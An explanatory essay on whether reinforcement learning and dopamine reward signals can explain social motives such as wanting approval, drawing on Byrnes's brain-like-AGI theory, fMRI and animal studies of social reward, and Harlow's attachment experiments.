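# Social Instincts and the Brain's Reward System: Can Reinforcement Learning Explain Why People Care About Each Other?

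## What would it mean to explain a social motive by reinforcement learning?

Social motives are desires about other people, such as wanting a friend to be happy, a rival to fail, or a colleague we respect to think well of us. Reinforcement learning is how an animal or a computer program comes to favour whatever has led to good results before. Many neuroscientists think the brain runs some version of it, and the theory has done well at explaining how thirsty mice learn when rewarded with drops of sugar water. It is much less clear whether it can explain friendship, pride or conscience. Such an explanation would have to identify the brain signal that does the reinforcing and what triggers it.

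Suppose Ingrid translates novels, and Paul, an older translator whose judgement she respects, writes to her that her latest chapter is the best version of that book he has read. She is happy about it for a week. She rereads the message, starts work earlier than usual, and wonders what Paul would think of the next chapter as she revises it. The message brought her no money or contract, and the same praise from a stranger who never reads novels would have pleased her for an afternoon at most. Saying that people like praise restates what happened without explaining what went on in her head, why Paul's praise had this effect, or why it changed how she worked.

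### Reward, value and surprise

"Reward" here means a signal inside the brain or program that reinforces what came just before it. A reward can also be negative, which teaches the learner to avoid what came before. Paul's message is not a reward in this sense. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has developed a detailed theory of social drives, makes the same point about food in *Social drives 1* (2025). Cheese is not itself a reward, he writes, though eating it probably triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse's brain.

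The learner also keeps an estimate of how much reward a situation leads to. This is the situation's learned value, V. After each experience the learner corrects the estimate:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The reward received is r. The reward prediction error, r − V, is the difference between that reward and the estimate, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each error changes the estimate.

Suppose that Paul praises every chapter Ingrid sends him, that her brain produces a reward of 1 each time, and that α is 0.1. She expects nothing at first, so V is 0. The first praise produces an error of 1 and raises V to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and raises V by 0.09, to 0.19. V reaches about 0.65 after ten chapters and about 0.9 after twenty-two. Each compliment raises V by less than the one before, because she expects it more. If Paul says nothing about the eleventh chapter, the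 reward is 0, the error is about −0.65, and V drops to about 0.59. The same silence before he had ever praised her would have produced no error, because she expected no praise.

This treats each message as a single event, but usually some sign comes first, such as Paul's name in the inbox. Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm developed by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, handles the order of events by comparing each moment with the next. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) gives its error as δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), where γ discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, an ordinary inbox has a value of 0, and Paul's name has acquired a value of 0.65. When the name appears there is no reward yet, but the error is already 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59. When she opens the message and reads the praise,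 the error is only 1 − 0.65, or 0.35, so most of the surprise has moved from the praise to the name.

When Ingrid first read the message, the radio was on, she was drinking coffee, and she was thinking about Paul and about a risky choice she had made on the third page. The surprise has to change the value of something, and working out which of these should get the credit is the problem of credit assignment. On Byrnes's account, the concepts active immediately before the reward get the credit, and repetition corrects mistakes. Ingrid drinks coffee on many mornings without being praised, so coffee loses the value it gained, while risky choices that Paul notices keep theirs.

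Habit needs only stored values. If sending chapters to Paul has a high V, Ingrid sends them, whether or not she pictures what will follow. Planning also needs a world model, a learned picture of what leads to what, so that the learner can try out actions in thought. If a friend mentions that Paul loathes footnotes, Ingrid can cut hers that evening, even though footnotes have never lost her any praise. With habit alone, she would keep them until they had led to a disappointing response. Reinforcement learning that plans this way is called model-based, and in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes the brain as running a version of it that nobody has yet invented.

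### What the brain seems to do

The best evidence that brains do anything like this comes from dopamine. The midbrain cells that release it briefly change their firing in a way that looks a lot like r − V, which suggests that dopamine carries the error. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) gives the standard finding that the cells fire more when a reward is better than expected, stay at about the same rate when it is as expected, and slow down or pause when an expected reward fails to come.

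Much of that dopamine goes to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. There, according to *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, it acts as a teaching signal that adjusts the connections from the cortex. Both recordings and experiments that use light to control the dopamine cells support this. In Ingrid's case, the cortex would supply the thought of sending Paul a chapter, the striatum would hold something like its value, and dopamine would correct that value when he replied.

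None of this explains where r comes from. For hunger and pain, it comes largely from inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are evolutionarily old structures. These circuits make eating good when the body needs food and make injury bad. Such rewards are called primary rewards, and the inherited mechanism behind one is called an innate drive. The open question is whether any innate drive responds to Paul's good opinion.

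### The quarrel over dopamine

The prediction-error theory is no longer as secure as it was. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, measured dopamine in the part of the striatum where the theory had its strongest support. They ran eleven tests for which the theory and their own rival theory predicted different, often opposite, results. In the simplest, mice that had never taken part in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random moments, about twelve seconds apart on average. According to the prediction-error theory, the earliest drops should have caused the largest errors, because the mice had no reason to expect them. Instead, the dopamine response grew with experience in every animal, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

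In their rival theory, ANCCR (for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), the animal looks back when something meaningful happens and checks which events preceded it more often than expected by chance. Dopamine then marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. ANCCR still includes some prediction errors, such as errors about how often events occur.

Qian and colleagues answered with an experiment on 30 mice. Water followed an odour three times in four. The experimenters then gave extra water, without warning to some mice and after a different odour to others. The unannounced water made the mice lick less at the original odour and sharply reduced their dopamine response to it. With announced water, licking held steady and the dopamine response fell less. The original odour preceded the same share of rewards in both groups, so ANCCR has trouble telling the groups apart.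 Temporal-difference learning can distinguish them if the mice also attach a value to the gaps between trials. Unannounced water makes waiting worth more, so the odour is less of an improvement on waiting.

That "if" matters because a theorist who can freely choose how an animal divides up time can fit almost any result, as Jeong and colleagues had already complained. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), including two of Qian's co-authors, concede in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* that the theory in its original form is "probably too simple".

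The argument has continued through 2026. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, trained mice on two tones that each predicted sugar, then stopped giving sugar after one of them. Mice that heard only the unrewarded tone stopped licking, but started again within a few trials once the sugar came back. Mice that kept getting sugar after the other tone relearned much more slowly, and 40% of them never relearned at all. This fits the backward-looking theory, in which every reward that arrives without the tone is evidence that the tone doesn't cause rewards. But *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, June 2026) reports a finding about the wiring around dopamine cells that favours the prediction-error theory.

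The fixed learning rate α in the arithmetic above is a simplification. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that mice learned a link between a tone and sugar in about 9 pairings when the pairings came ten minutes apart, but needed about 94 when they came one minute apart. The total time was about the same. If anything similar holds for praise, which is very different from sugar water, ten compliments spread over a year would teach Ingrid about as much as a hundred over the same year.

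This dispute matters less for social motives than it may seem to. ANCCR also starts with innately meaningful events, from which other events acquire meaning, so its defenders would still have to explain why Paul's opinion means anything. The dispute matters more for unlearning. Byrnes holds that a want which stops predicting reward will soon disappear. The results in mice suggest only that the animal stops acting on the association, which may itself survive for a long time. The argument that a motive can't be a mere by-product, because the brain would otherwise have unlearned it, is therefore safer when applied to what people do than to what their brains have stored.

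### A learner and a steerer

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes bases his account of social motives on a division of the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, chiefly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts life more or less blank and acquires all its knowledge through learning. The Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs rules specified by the genome and issues the primary rewards. Its circuits can still change with experience. For example, an inherited circuit can keep a tally, much as a video game tracks a player's health without learning any concepts.

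He gives several arguments that all motives, including high-minded ones, originate in the steering part. If MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning, always received zero reward, it would make random moves forever and never start to pursue justice. He also points to research in rodents that has found small groups of hypothalamic cells that orchestrate aggression and others that orchestrate parenting. An essay in the magazine Asterisk adds that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the specific inherited rules are there. The same essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

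The MuZero argument correctly shows that a learner of this type needs some reward, but not that any of the rewards must be social, since a taste for company might in principle develop from rewards for food and warmth.

The split is contested. Byrnes names as opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules and so would probably deny that the cortex starts from scratch. Other critics speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex at birth resembles an AI model that has already had useful training. If these critics are right, Ingrid may have been born with something like a ready-made idea of another person's regard, which an inherited circuit could have located much more easily. Byrnes calls the split "rock-solid" in his own mind, but many people who study the mind would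 be less certain, and it is better treated as a hypothesis.

But the problem is hard even if we claim only that Ingrid was not born with the concept of Paul's opinion of her translations. She had to learn who Paul is, what translation is and what counts as doing it well, and an inherited circuit somehow has to respond to the concept she learned. Byrnes calls this difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

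### Three things that "because she wants his approval" runs together

Ingrid's desire is learned from a reward, which is a brief signal in her brain. In Byrnes's usage, a desire is a learned concept that was active just before reward and now seems good as an end in itself, so Ingrid wants Paul to think well of her work much as she might want a nap. If humans have a drive to enjoy the esteem of capable people, perhaps it evolved because ancestors who had it behaved in ways that won them allies and food. This evolutionary reason is separate from both the reward and the desire, and Ingrid need not be thinking of it.

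As the Asterisk essay points out, a reward for survival or reproduction itself would come far too late to teach an animal anything. Evolution therefore had to work through intermediate rewards that arrive in time to shape behaviour, such as those for warmth, food, play and possibly the regard of others.

People sometimes want a thing only as a means to something else, as when someone climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater and has the sweater in mind on every step. If Ingrid valued Paul's esteem only because it would help her career, her career ought to be somewhere in her thoughts too. But she isn't thinking about contracts when she rereads the message, so to explain her motive by reinforcement learning, we have to assume that reward follows closely on the esteem itself, or on the thought of it.

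That last phrase matters because most of her week's pleasure came without any new message. Byrnes gives the example of a person who hears a puzzling remark and realises an hour later that it was a compliment. The thought alone triggers the reward. The update rule on its own can't produce this. By Thursday the message no longer surprises her, so r − V should be close to zero each time she reads it. Perhaps remembering the praise triggers the inherited circuit again. Or perhaps her pleasure depends less on prediction errors than on value, because her future as a translator now looks better than it did on Sunday. The update rule is compatible with both explanations, so a theory of praise would have to specify which one applies.

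### What would count as an explanation

People who work on AI alignment sometimes ask for a "gears-level" explanation, one in which changing any part has definite consequences for the rest. For Byrnes, this means "legible pseudocode", a program written in readable steps, that fits everyday behaviour, makes evolutionary sense and could run on actual neurons.

Hunger is a good example of how to explain a motive. In the comments under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes one group of hypothalamic neurons that is active when an animal is hungry and a neighbouring group that is active when it is full. The two groups inhibit each other. The hunger cells also raise the animal's tolerance for pain, and the fullness cells raise its sex drive. Researchers can test this explanation by finding these cells, interfering with them and checking whether their predictions about the effects are wrong.

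For Ingrid's glow, an account of the same standard would have to supply five things:

1. The input that triggers the reward, in a form the circuit can receive. "Praise from someone I respect" is how Ingrid would put it, and no hypothalamus can read that sentence.
2. The rule that turns the input into a quantity of reward. It should give more for Paul than for the stranger, and a negative number if Paul sneers.
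3. The learning that follows: why she starts work earlier, why Paul comes to mind while she revises, and what becomes of all this if he never writes again.
4. The tissue that does the work, down to particular groups of cells.
5. Predictions that could fail. Silencing the right cells, for example, should leave an animal indifferent to social approval while sugar still tastes good to it. The dopamine dispute has been useful precisely because both sides went looking for experiments on which they disagreed.

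Naming a drive covers little of this list. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes proposes an innate "drive to feel liked / admired", especially by people one likes or admires. That describes Ingrid and Paul very well, but without a trigger and a rule, it only names what needs explaining. Byrnes has since proposed both, and his theory is more specific than most. Part of it depends on two groups of neurons, one for treating a person as a friend and one for treating them as an enemy. As far as he knows, nobody has found these neurons yet.

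Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. They study social motives because someone may one day build an AI that learns much as the brain does, and its programmers would have to write the reward function themselves. Byrnes expects that the wrong reward function would make the AI callously indifferent to human welfare, so he wants to know how the human one sometimes produces people who care about each other.

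## Does the brain treat company and praise as rewards?

For about twenty years, neuroscientists have been looking for reward signals that respond to other people. Many now think the brain handles praise, smiles and company much as it handles food and money, but that view combines three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that the brain treats company and praise as rewards can mean three things. The weakest is that brain scans show extra activity in roughly the same place when people win money and when they get a compliment. A stronger claim is that the brain uses the same code for both, with the same cells responding in the same way. The claim that matters most for reinforcement learning is that people and animals learn from praise and company, by doing more of whatever brought them and coming to value the signs that predict them.

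If company or praise activates the same brain region as other rewards, that doesn't show that the same neurons are responding, or that the response changes what the person does afterwards.

### The same region

The best-known experiment appears in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (Izuma, Saito and Sadato, 2008). The researchers scanned 19 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a rough guide to how active the nearby nerve cells are. On the first day, the participants gambled by picking one of three cards to win 0, 30 or 60 yen. The researchers had decided in advance whether each block of eight picks would pay a lot, a little or nothing. Afterwards, the participants filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves on video, and the researchers told them that other people would judge them on both.

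On the second day, each participant lay in the scanner and saw their own photograph next to a word or phrase that supposedly gave those people's impression of them. The experimenters had actually chosen the words, so that everyone received the same mixture of flattering and lukewarm descriptions. Participants also read descriptions of other people, to check whether pleasant words are pleasant no matter whom they describe.

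In an experiment by Izuma and colleagues, favorable judgments of the participants activated their striatum, in areas that overlapped with those activated by money. Izuma and colleagues took this as support for a "common neural currency", the idea that the brain values all kinds of reward on one scale. But the participants could do nothing to earn better judgments, so the experiment couldn't have shown that praise reinforces behavior.

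*Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward* (2024) also found that social and monetary incentives activated a shared network, which included the lower part of the striatum. Company, like praise, seems to act as a reward. *Increased frequency of social interaction is associated with enjoyment enhancement* (2016) reports that when 38 adults played a ball-tossing game, being thrown the ball more often raised activity in the right lower striatum. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* (2025), a small study of 20 people, found a more complicated pattern. Waiting for a social or monetary reward activated the upper striatum, but receiving one mainly activated areas towards the back of the brain, including visual ones.

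In *Your smile won't affect me* (2023), the lower striatum responded to the prospect of a smiling face but not to the prospect of money. The money was shown as pictures of wallets, which participants rated as less rewarding than the faces. People do care about money despite this result, so the lack of a response to praise in a scan isn't strong evidence that people don't value praise.

Inferring reward from brain activity is also risky. *On the relationship between the social brain, social connectedness, and wellbeing* (2023) acknowledges that the usual interpretation assumes that whatever engages these regions is rewarding. But the striatum is also involved in attention and in choosing actions, and praise attracts attention. Even if the activity reflects reward, it could represent the reward itself (r), the learned value of the situation (V) or the prediction error (r − V). Izuma's design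 can't separate these, because it involved no learning that would make them differ.

### The same code

The smallest unit in an fMRI image contains a very large number of nerve cells, so two separate groups of cells side by side can look like one. This has misled researchers before. Physical pain and social rejection activate the same brain areas, which led some to argue that rejection literally hurts. A later team found that pain and rejection produce different fine patterns of activity within those areas.

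Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, applied this kind of test to the original data from the 19 participants, checking whether the pattern of activity across a region for a large win resembled the pattern for high praise. The two patterns resembled each other in the left caudate, part of the striatum, with an average correlation of 0.069, but not in the left putamen, where the original overlap had been among the strongest.

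They then trained a program to tell large wins from no wins using activity in the left caudate, and tested it on the praise data. It distinguished high praise from neutral verdicts 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program trained on praise and tested on money was right 55.3% of the time. A wider search of the striatum also found the similarity between praise and money in the left and right nucleus accumbens, a region of the lower striatum often studied in reward research.

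Those results are above chance, but the effects are small, and Wake and Izuma conclude that only a small subset of cells is likely to respond to both. Another of their results calls for even more caution. The pattern for high praise of oneself resembled the pattern for faint praise of somebody else in all four regions they examined, but resembled the pattern for money in only one. They tentatively suggest that this could be pleasure at another person's poor showing. But the pattern for faint praise of others was reliable in only two of the four regions, so the resemblance may also be a sign that small correlations from 19 people are hard to interpret.

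Recordings from single cells give a clearer answer, though they come from monkeys looking at pictures. Klein and Platt (2013), in *Social Information Signaling by Neurons in Primate Striatum*, recorded 151 striatal cells in two male macaques. A monkey got juice and then a picture for looking at one target, and only juice for looking at the other. The picture was a dominant male's face, a subordinate male's face, a female's hindquarters or a plain grey square. By varying the amount of juice, the experimenters measured how much of it a monkey would give up to see each picture. The monkeys gave up a little juice to see the hindquarters, and preferred dominant faces to subordinate ones.

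When a monkey chose the picture, 36% of the cells carried information about what kind of picture it was and 30% carried information about the juice. Only 6% did both, compared with the 11% or so (0.36 × 0.30) expected if the two properties were unrelated. The cells also didn't generally fire more for outcomes the monkey liked better. Their activity seemed to reflect which outcome was coming more than how good it was.

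The same thing happens when neither reward is social, so it doesn't prove that the brain has a separate system for social rewards. Wake and Izuma cite recordings in which only 8% of cells in the rat accumbens responded to both juice and a drug, and recordings in monkeys in which none did. The striatum may represent different outcomes separately, whether or not they are social.

The answer also depends on the part of the brain. Kunimatsu, Amita and Hikosaka (2024), in *Neuronal response of the primate striatum tail*, found cells in the tail of the monkey striatum that respond strongly to the faces of familiar people and also encode the long-term value of objects. Cells that responded more strongly to familiarity also tended to respond more strongly to value. But a laboratory monkey probably associates familiar people with food, so the faces may have had value for the same reason as the objects.

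Ruff and Fehr (2014), in *The neurobiology of rewards and values in social decision making*, describe two views. One is that the brain values social and non-social things by identical processes. The other is that evolution has supplied dedicated circuits for valuing what involves other people. The evidence from monkeys fits a mixture better than either view alone. According to Chang, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *Neuroethology of Primate Social Behavior*, specialised mechanisms, such as cells that respond to faces, are more common where social information enters the brain, while general-purpose mechanisms are more common near the stages that control movement. The stages in between have some of each.

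A monkey that gives up juice to see a picture must be comparing the two somewhere in its brain. Klein and Platt cite earlier work in which cells in the parietal cortex, an area that helps to direct the eyes, signalled the combined value of the juice and the picture. So the brain may well value both on a common scale, even if the striatum is not where it does so. For a theory of social motives, it is enough that praise and juice can both change what an animal does next.

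### Approval as a teacher

In *Social and monetary reward learning engage overlapping neural substrates* (2012), Lin, Adolphs and Rangel tested whether people learn from approval by giving them two learning tasks that were identical except for the outcome. Choices led to winning or losing money in one task and to pictures of smiling or angry people in the other. In both tasks, activity in shared parts of the striatum tracked the prediction error, and activity in shared parts of the prefrontal cortex tracked the value of the options and the size of the reward. In *Social and non-social feedback stimuli lead to comparable levels of reward learning* (2023), Sailer, Wurm and Pfabigan found in an online task that people learned about equally well from social and non-social feedback.

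In *Behavioral and neural properties of social reinforcement learning* (2011), Rebecca Jones and colleagues tested something closer to being liked than seeing a photograph of a smiling stranger. Adults in a scanner received positive social feedback from three peers, each at a different rate. Over the session, the participants responded faster to the faces of the peers who accepted them more often, and rated those peers as more likeable. A learning model with prediction errors fitted the results, and activity in the lower striatum followed the expectations that the model calculated. The peers' faces seem to have acquired value much as Paul's name did for Ingrid.

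Who gives the approval matters too. Hughes, Leong and colleagues (2018), in *Wanting to like*, showed 22 single heterosexual men photographs of women who had supposedly rated the men's own photographs. Each man rated a woman's attractiveness and then, on most trials, saw her rating of him, which was actually random. Good ratings raised activity in reward-related areas only when they came from women the man already liked. The stronger this response, the more his own rating of her rose when he saw her again a few minutes later. The result is consistent with Ingrid caring much more about Paul's verdict than a stranger's, though attraction to a photograph is very different from a translator's respect for an older colleague.

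*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test outside the laboratory. The researchers analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and the rest on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated posting a picture like an animal pressing a lever, and the "likes" that followed like the food pellets it gets in return. Their model predicts when a person will post again.

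The reasoning comes from a theory of how fast animals work for food. Let τ be the time between posts. Posting in quick succession takes effort, and in a simple version of the theory the cost of that effort is C/τ, where C is how much the person minds it. Waiting also has a cost, because the person could have been collecting likes. If likes come in at an average rate R̄, that cost is R̄τ. The total is lowest when

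τ = √(C/R̄)

With C at 4 and R̄ at 1, the best gap is 2 days. If R̄ rises to 4, the best gap falls to 1 day. A person whose posts have been earning more likes should therefore post sooner.

On Instagram, the gap between a person's posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when their recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, it was between 8% and 18% shorter. The learning model predicted the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of Instagram users. Others hardly seemed to respond to likes at all.

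Records of this kind can't show what caused what, because a holiday, for example, could bring someone both more likes and more photographs to post. So Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post humorous images whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The experimenters controlled the likes, and halfway through they switched each person from few (0 to 9 per post) to many (10 to 19), or the reverse. Receiving fewer likes caused people to take 10.9% longer between posts, a modest effect.

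This is good evidence that approval changes behaviour as a reward would. The model predicts when someone will post, not what they will post, so it fits Ingrid starting work earlier but doesn't cover the risky choices she makes on the page. The evidence also doesn't show that people post mainly for likes, and Lindström and colleagues allow for other motives, such as self-expression.

### Mice that seek company

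Researchers can interfere with particular cells in a mouse and see whether company loses its effect, which they can't do with volunteers in a scanner. Gül Dölen and colleagues did this in *Social reward requires coordinated activity of nucleus accumbens oxytocin and serotonin* (2013). They kept young mice with their companions on one kind of bedding and alone on another. When the mice could later choose, they spent more time on the bedding they associated with company. This is a standard test for drugs and food, and it directly measures whether mice learn from company, because they value the bedding only for what happened there.

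The team then traced part of the mechanism. Oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals within the brain, weakened certain connections in the accumbens. This effect required serotonin, which the accumbens gets from a brainstem structure called the dorsal raphe. When the researchers deleted the oxytocin receptors in the dorsal raphe, the mice no longer came to prefer the bedding linked to company. Blocking one type of serotonin receptor in the accumbens also eliminated the preference.

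One weakness of the experiment is that the alternative to company was isolation, so the mice may have learned that the bedding they had when alone was bad rather than that the shared bedding was good. In reinforcement learning, the difference is whether the learned value is negative or positive, and animals can learn from relief from something bad as well as from reward. But a theory of why animals seek company would need to distinguish between the two.

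In *Natural neural projection dynamics underlying social behavior* (2014), Lisa Gunaydin and colleagues recorded activity in the fibres that run from the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine cells, to the accumbens. The activity tracked a mouse's encounters with another mouse more closely than its encounters with an unfamiliar object. When the researchers used light to stimulate the cells behind this pathway, the mice became more sociable. This shows that dopamine is a cause of social approach, but not that company itself is reinforcing, because the experimenters were supplying the signal.

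Clément Solié and colleagues (2022) closed much of this gap in *VTA dopamine neuron activity encodes social interaction and promotes reinforcement learning through social prediction error*. Their mice learned a task in which the reward was contact with another mouse. The dopamine cells signalled a social prediction error, and the researchers found that this activity drove the learning. This is the closest match yet to the theory, with the same r − V but contact with another mouse as the reward instead of sugar water. The dispute about what dopamine signals mean applies to this result too.

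Novelty may add to the appeal of company without accounting for all of it. It is a possible confound because the dopamine cells in that study became more active when a mouse met a stranger, and mice like to investigate new things. But Gunaydin's unfamiliar objects didn't have the same effect, and Dölen's mice came to prefer a place where they had been with companions they already knew.

More recent work suggests that mice have something like an appetite for company. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Ding Liu and colleagues describe two groups of cells in the hypothalamus, one active while a mouse is isolated and the other when it rejoins its companions. These cells control how mice behave when they need company and when they have had enough. The mice needed touch to satisfy their need for company. The two groups resemble the paired hunger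 and fullness cells that Byrnes gives as a model explanation, which suggests that the reward from company, like the reward from food, depends on how much the animal has had lately.

### What makes a reward social?

The mechanism found in mice can safely be used to explain how people respond to praise only if both sets of studies concern the same thing. Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues, in *Defining Social Reward*, reviewed 384 experimental studies that used the term "social reward", with 42,118 human and animal subjects in all, and found no agreed definition.

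The stimuli in these studies were sorted into twenty themes, including smiles, touch, humour, play, status, sexual stimuli and feedback on performance. Human studies relied heavily on visual stimuli, which people usually viewed alone on a screen. Animal studies mostly used real encounters with another animal that could be smelled, touched and chased. Researchers disagree about whether a social reward has to come from someone who means it for the recipient, which would rule out a stock photograph of a smile. They also disagree about whether any social reward is primary, as some claim for happy faces and touch, or whether all of them get their value from needs such as food and shelter.

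Only 14% of the human studies measured learning, compared with 56% of the animal studies. The evidence that social events produce learning therefore comes disproportionately from rodents in physical contact, while the evidence about praise comes mostly from people lying still and reading or looking at pictures. We can learn little from a mouse's preference for the bedding where it huddled about why people value a compliment from someone they know more than one from a stranger.

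Stijovic and colleagues propose classifying social rewards by how many senses they engage and by whether two individuals are responding to each other at the time. That would make experiments easier to compare. Paul's message would score low on both measures, because it reached Ingrid as text on a screen hours after he wrote it, yet it kept her happy for a week. Its value as a reward must have depended on what she knew about Paul.

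### The trouble with money

Money is difficult to use as a comparison for social rewards, because people learn its value from what it buys. When the same part of the striatum responds to winning money and to a compliment, it may be responding to two learned values. Even if the brain encoded both in exactly the same way, we still wouldn't know whether praise draws on an inherited reward.

Tests of learning have the same problem. In temporal-difference learning, an event can cause learning without producing any primary reward, as Paul's name in the inbox did. Suppose compliments aren't innately rewarding to Ingrid, but have led to dinners, contracts and help so often that being complimented now has a learned value of 0.8. With γ at 0.9 and no compliment expected, the error is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. An inherited drive that produced a reward of 0.72 for the compliment, with no further reward expected,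 would give the same error. In both cases, her dopamine cells would respond the same way and she would start work equally early the next morning.

Many things that nobody is born wanting can activate these circuits. In *Altered reward system reactivity for personalized circumscribed interests in autism* (2018), pictures of people's own special interests activated the reward system more than social rewards did across the whole sample, which included people without autism. The "like" on a social media post is a few decades old at most, so people must have learned to find it rewarding, even if they are born wanting what it stands for.

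The experiments on mice are harder to explain this way, because the preference for company depended on oxytocin and the need for company has its own cells in the hypothalamus. But oxytocin might help mice notice or recognise their companions without making them rewarding. Mice also spend weeks in a nest before they are tested, and they may have learned to value company there because it came with warmth and milk.

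## Are social rewards inborn or learned from food, warmth and safety?

The idea that animals like company because it first came with milk and warmth is old. According to *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958), most psychologists and sociologists in the 1950s believed it about people too. In their theory, usually called drive reduction, the basic motives were hunger, thirst, pain, sex and the like, and all other motives grew out of these. In this theory, a baby learns to love its mother because she feeds it and relieves its pain. Her value to the baby is entirely learned from the primary rewards of milk and relief.

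On the rival view, some social events trigger primary reward by themselves, so the reward is inborn. "Inborn" here means unlearned, which is how Carruthers uses "innate" in *Innateness in Mind*. He warns against equating it with "unalterable". People can learn to enjoy bitter tastes, for example, even though these are innately unpleasant. Similarly, experience may change how much someone likes company even if they were born liking it.

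The usual evidence that a trait is innate doesn't help much with social rewards. That evidence is that the trait would have helped our ancestors, that all humans have it, and that it appears early in life. But somebody fed and warmed every person now alive, so a liking for company learned in infancy would also be useful, universal and early. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that newborns prefer to look at faces within hours of birth, which leaves little time to learn the preference from being fed. But newborns could prefer looking at faces without finding company rewarding.

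### How a baby might learn to like people

The neuroscientist Shir Atzil, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and two colleagues presented the most developed modern version of the learning view in 2018. They start from allostasis, the brain's process of anticipating the body's needs and preparing to meet them before they arise. A newborn can do little of this alone. According to *What Is Social about Autism?*, a later statement of the theory, parents feed a newborn to regulate its diet and immune system, and sing to it and touch it to regulate its temperature and arousal.

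Suppose a baby's blood sugar falls and she cries. Her mother picks her up and feeds her, and the return to balance is rewarding. The same face, voice and smell accompany the relief every time, and through repetition the baby's brain learns to combine them into a concept that predicts relief. Atzil's team calls this concept "mommy", though it could be any caregiver. They suggest that the anterior insula, a part of the cortex that receives signals from both the body and the senses, does much of the combining. Before long, the mother's approach alone makes the baby's body prepare for milk, for example by releasing insulin, and the baby wants her mother near.

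They describe the learning with a rule much like the one for V:

μ₁ = μ₀ + τ(x − μ₀)

The brain's old prediction is μ₀, the signal it receives is x, and the corrected prediction is μ₁. The weight τ is large when the brain is unsure of its prediction and small when it is confident. Suppose a young baby expects no relief when she hears footsteps (0), gets full relief (1), and has a τ of 0.5. Her prediction rises to 0.5. Months later her prediction is 0.9 and τ has fallen to 0.1, so a single missed feed (0) lowers it only to 0.81. Reliable care therefore produces a confident prediction that an occasional disappointment changes only slightly. Atzil's team expects social concepts to be harder to learn when care is unreliable, as it might be from a parent with postpartum depression.

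The rule explains only how the baby comes to expect relief, so the theory must also assume that whatever predicts relief becomes rewarding. This is plausible because temporal-difference learning works that way. Other people can then become rewarding in the same way the mother did. The child learns that matching other people's rhythms and following their gaze brings more care, and through language she links even abstract ideas to the state of her body. On this view, Paul's message affects Ingrid so strongly because of a long chain of learning that began with someone feeding her.

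Atzil's team offers three kinds of evidence. In adults, the brain networks involved in social tasks overlap with those that regulate the body. Newborns lack the long-distance connections of those networks, and the main parts of one network don't synchronise until about six months of age. Finally, early care affects adult behaviour. Female rat pups born to inattentive mothers but fostered by attentive ones grow up to be attentive mothers.

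The overlap is weak evidence here for the same reasons as in the comparison of money and praise. The missing connections are mostly in the cortex, so a reward circuit in the hypothalamus could be working from birth. Atzil's team also concedes that an innate network might emerge only with experience. In rats, care can pass a style of mothering from one generation to the next, but that doesn't show whether the pups had to learn to like company.

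### The cloth mother and the wire mother

Harry Harlow's experiments on rhesus monkeys did the most to discredit the drive-reduction theory. His laboratory had been separating newborn monkeys from their mothers and bottle-feeding them. The babies clung to the cloth pads on their cage floors and threw tantrums when staff took the pads away for cleaning.

Harlow gave eight newborn monkeys two artificial mothers each. One was bare wire mesh, and the other was a block of wood padded with sponge rubber and covered in terry cloth. Four babies got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one. Over 165 days, both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother. In film footage published by Macmillan, one baby fed by the wire mother goes to her to eat and then climbs straight back onto the cloth mother. He spent 17 to 18 hours a day there. The monkeys fed by the wire mother also spent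 less time with her as they got older, although drive reduction predicts that they would grow more attached with every meal.

The cloth mother also calmed them. When the experimenters put a drum-beating toy bear in the cage, the babies ran to her, whichever mother had fed them. In a strange room, they clung to her and then explored. Harlow reported in *Love in Infant Monkeys* that without her, their scores for crying, crouching, rocking and thumb-sucking nearly tripled.

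Milk therefore can't be the main source of the attachment. Warmth is also unlikely to be, because babies left an electric heating pad for an unheated cloth mother, and heating the cloth mother didn't seem to make it more attractive. But Harlow notes that the laboratory was always comfortably warm, and that a cold room might have given different results.

The experiment is much weaker evidence against Atzil's theory, because touch is one of the ways caregivers regulate infants. Soft contact may be a primary reward, and the baby may learn to value whoever provides it. A block of wood covered in towelling is also an odd substitute for company.

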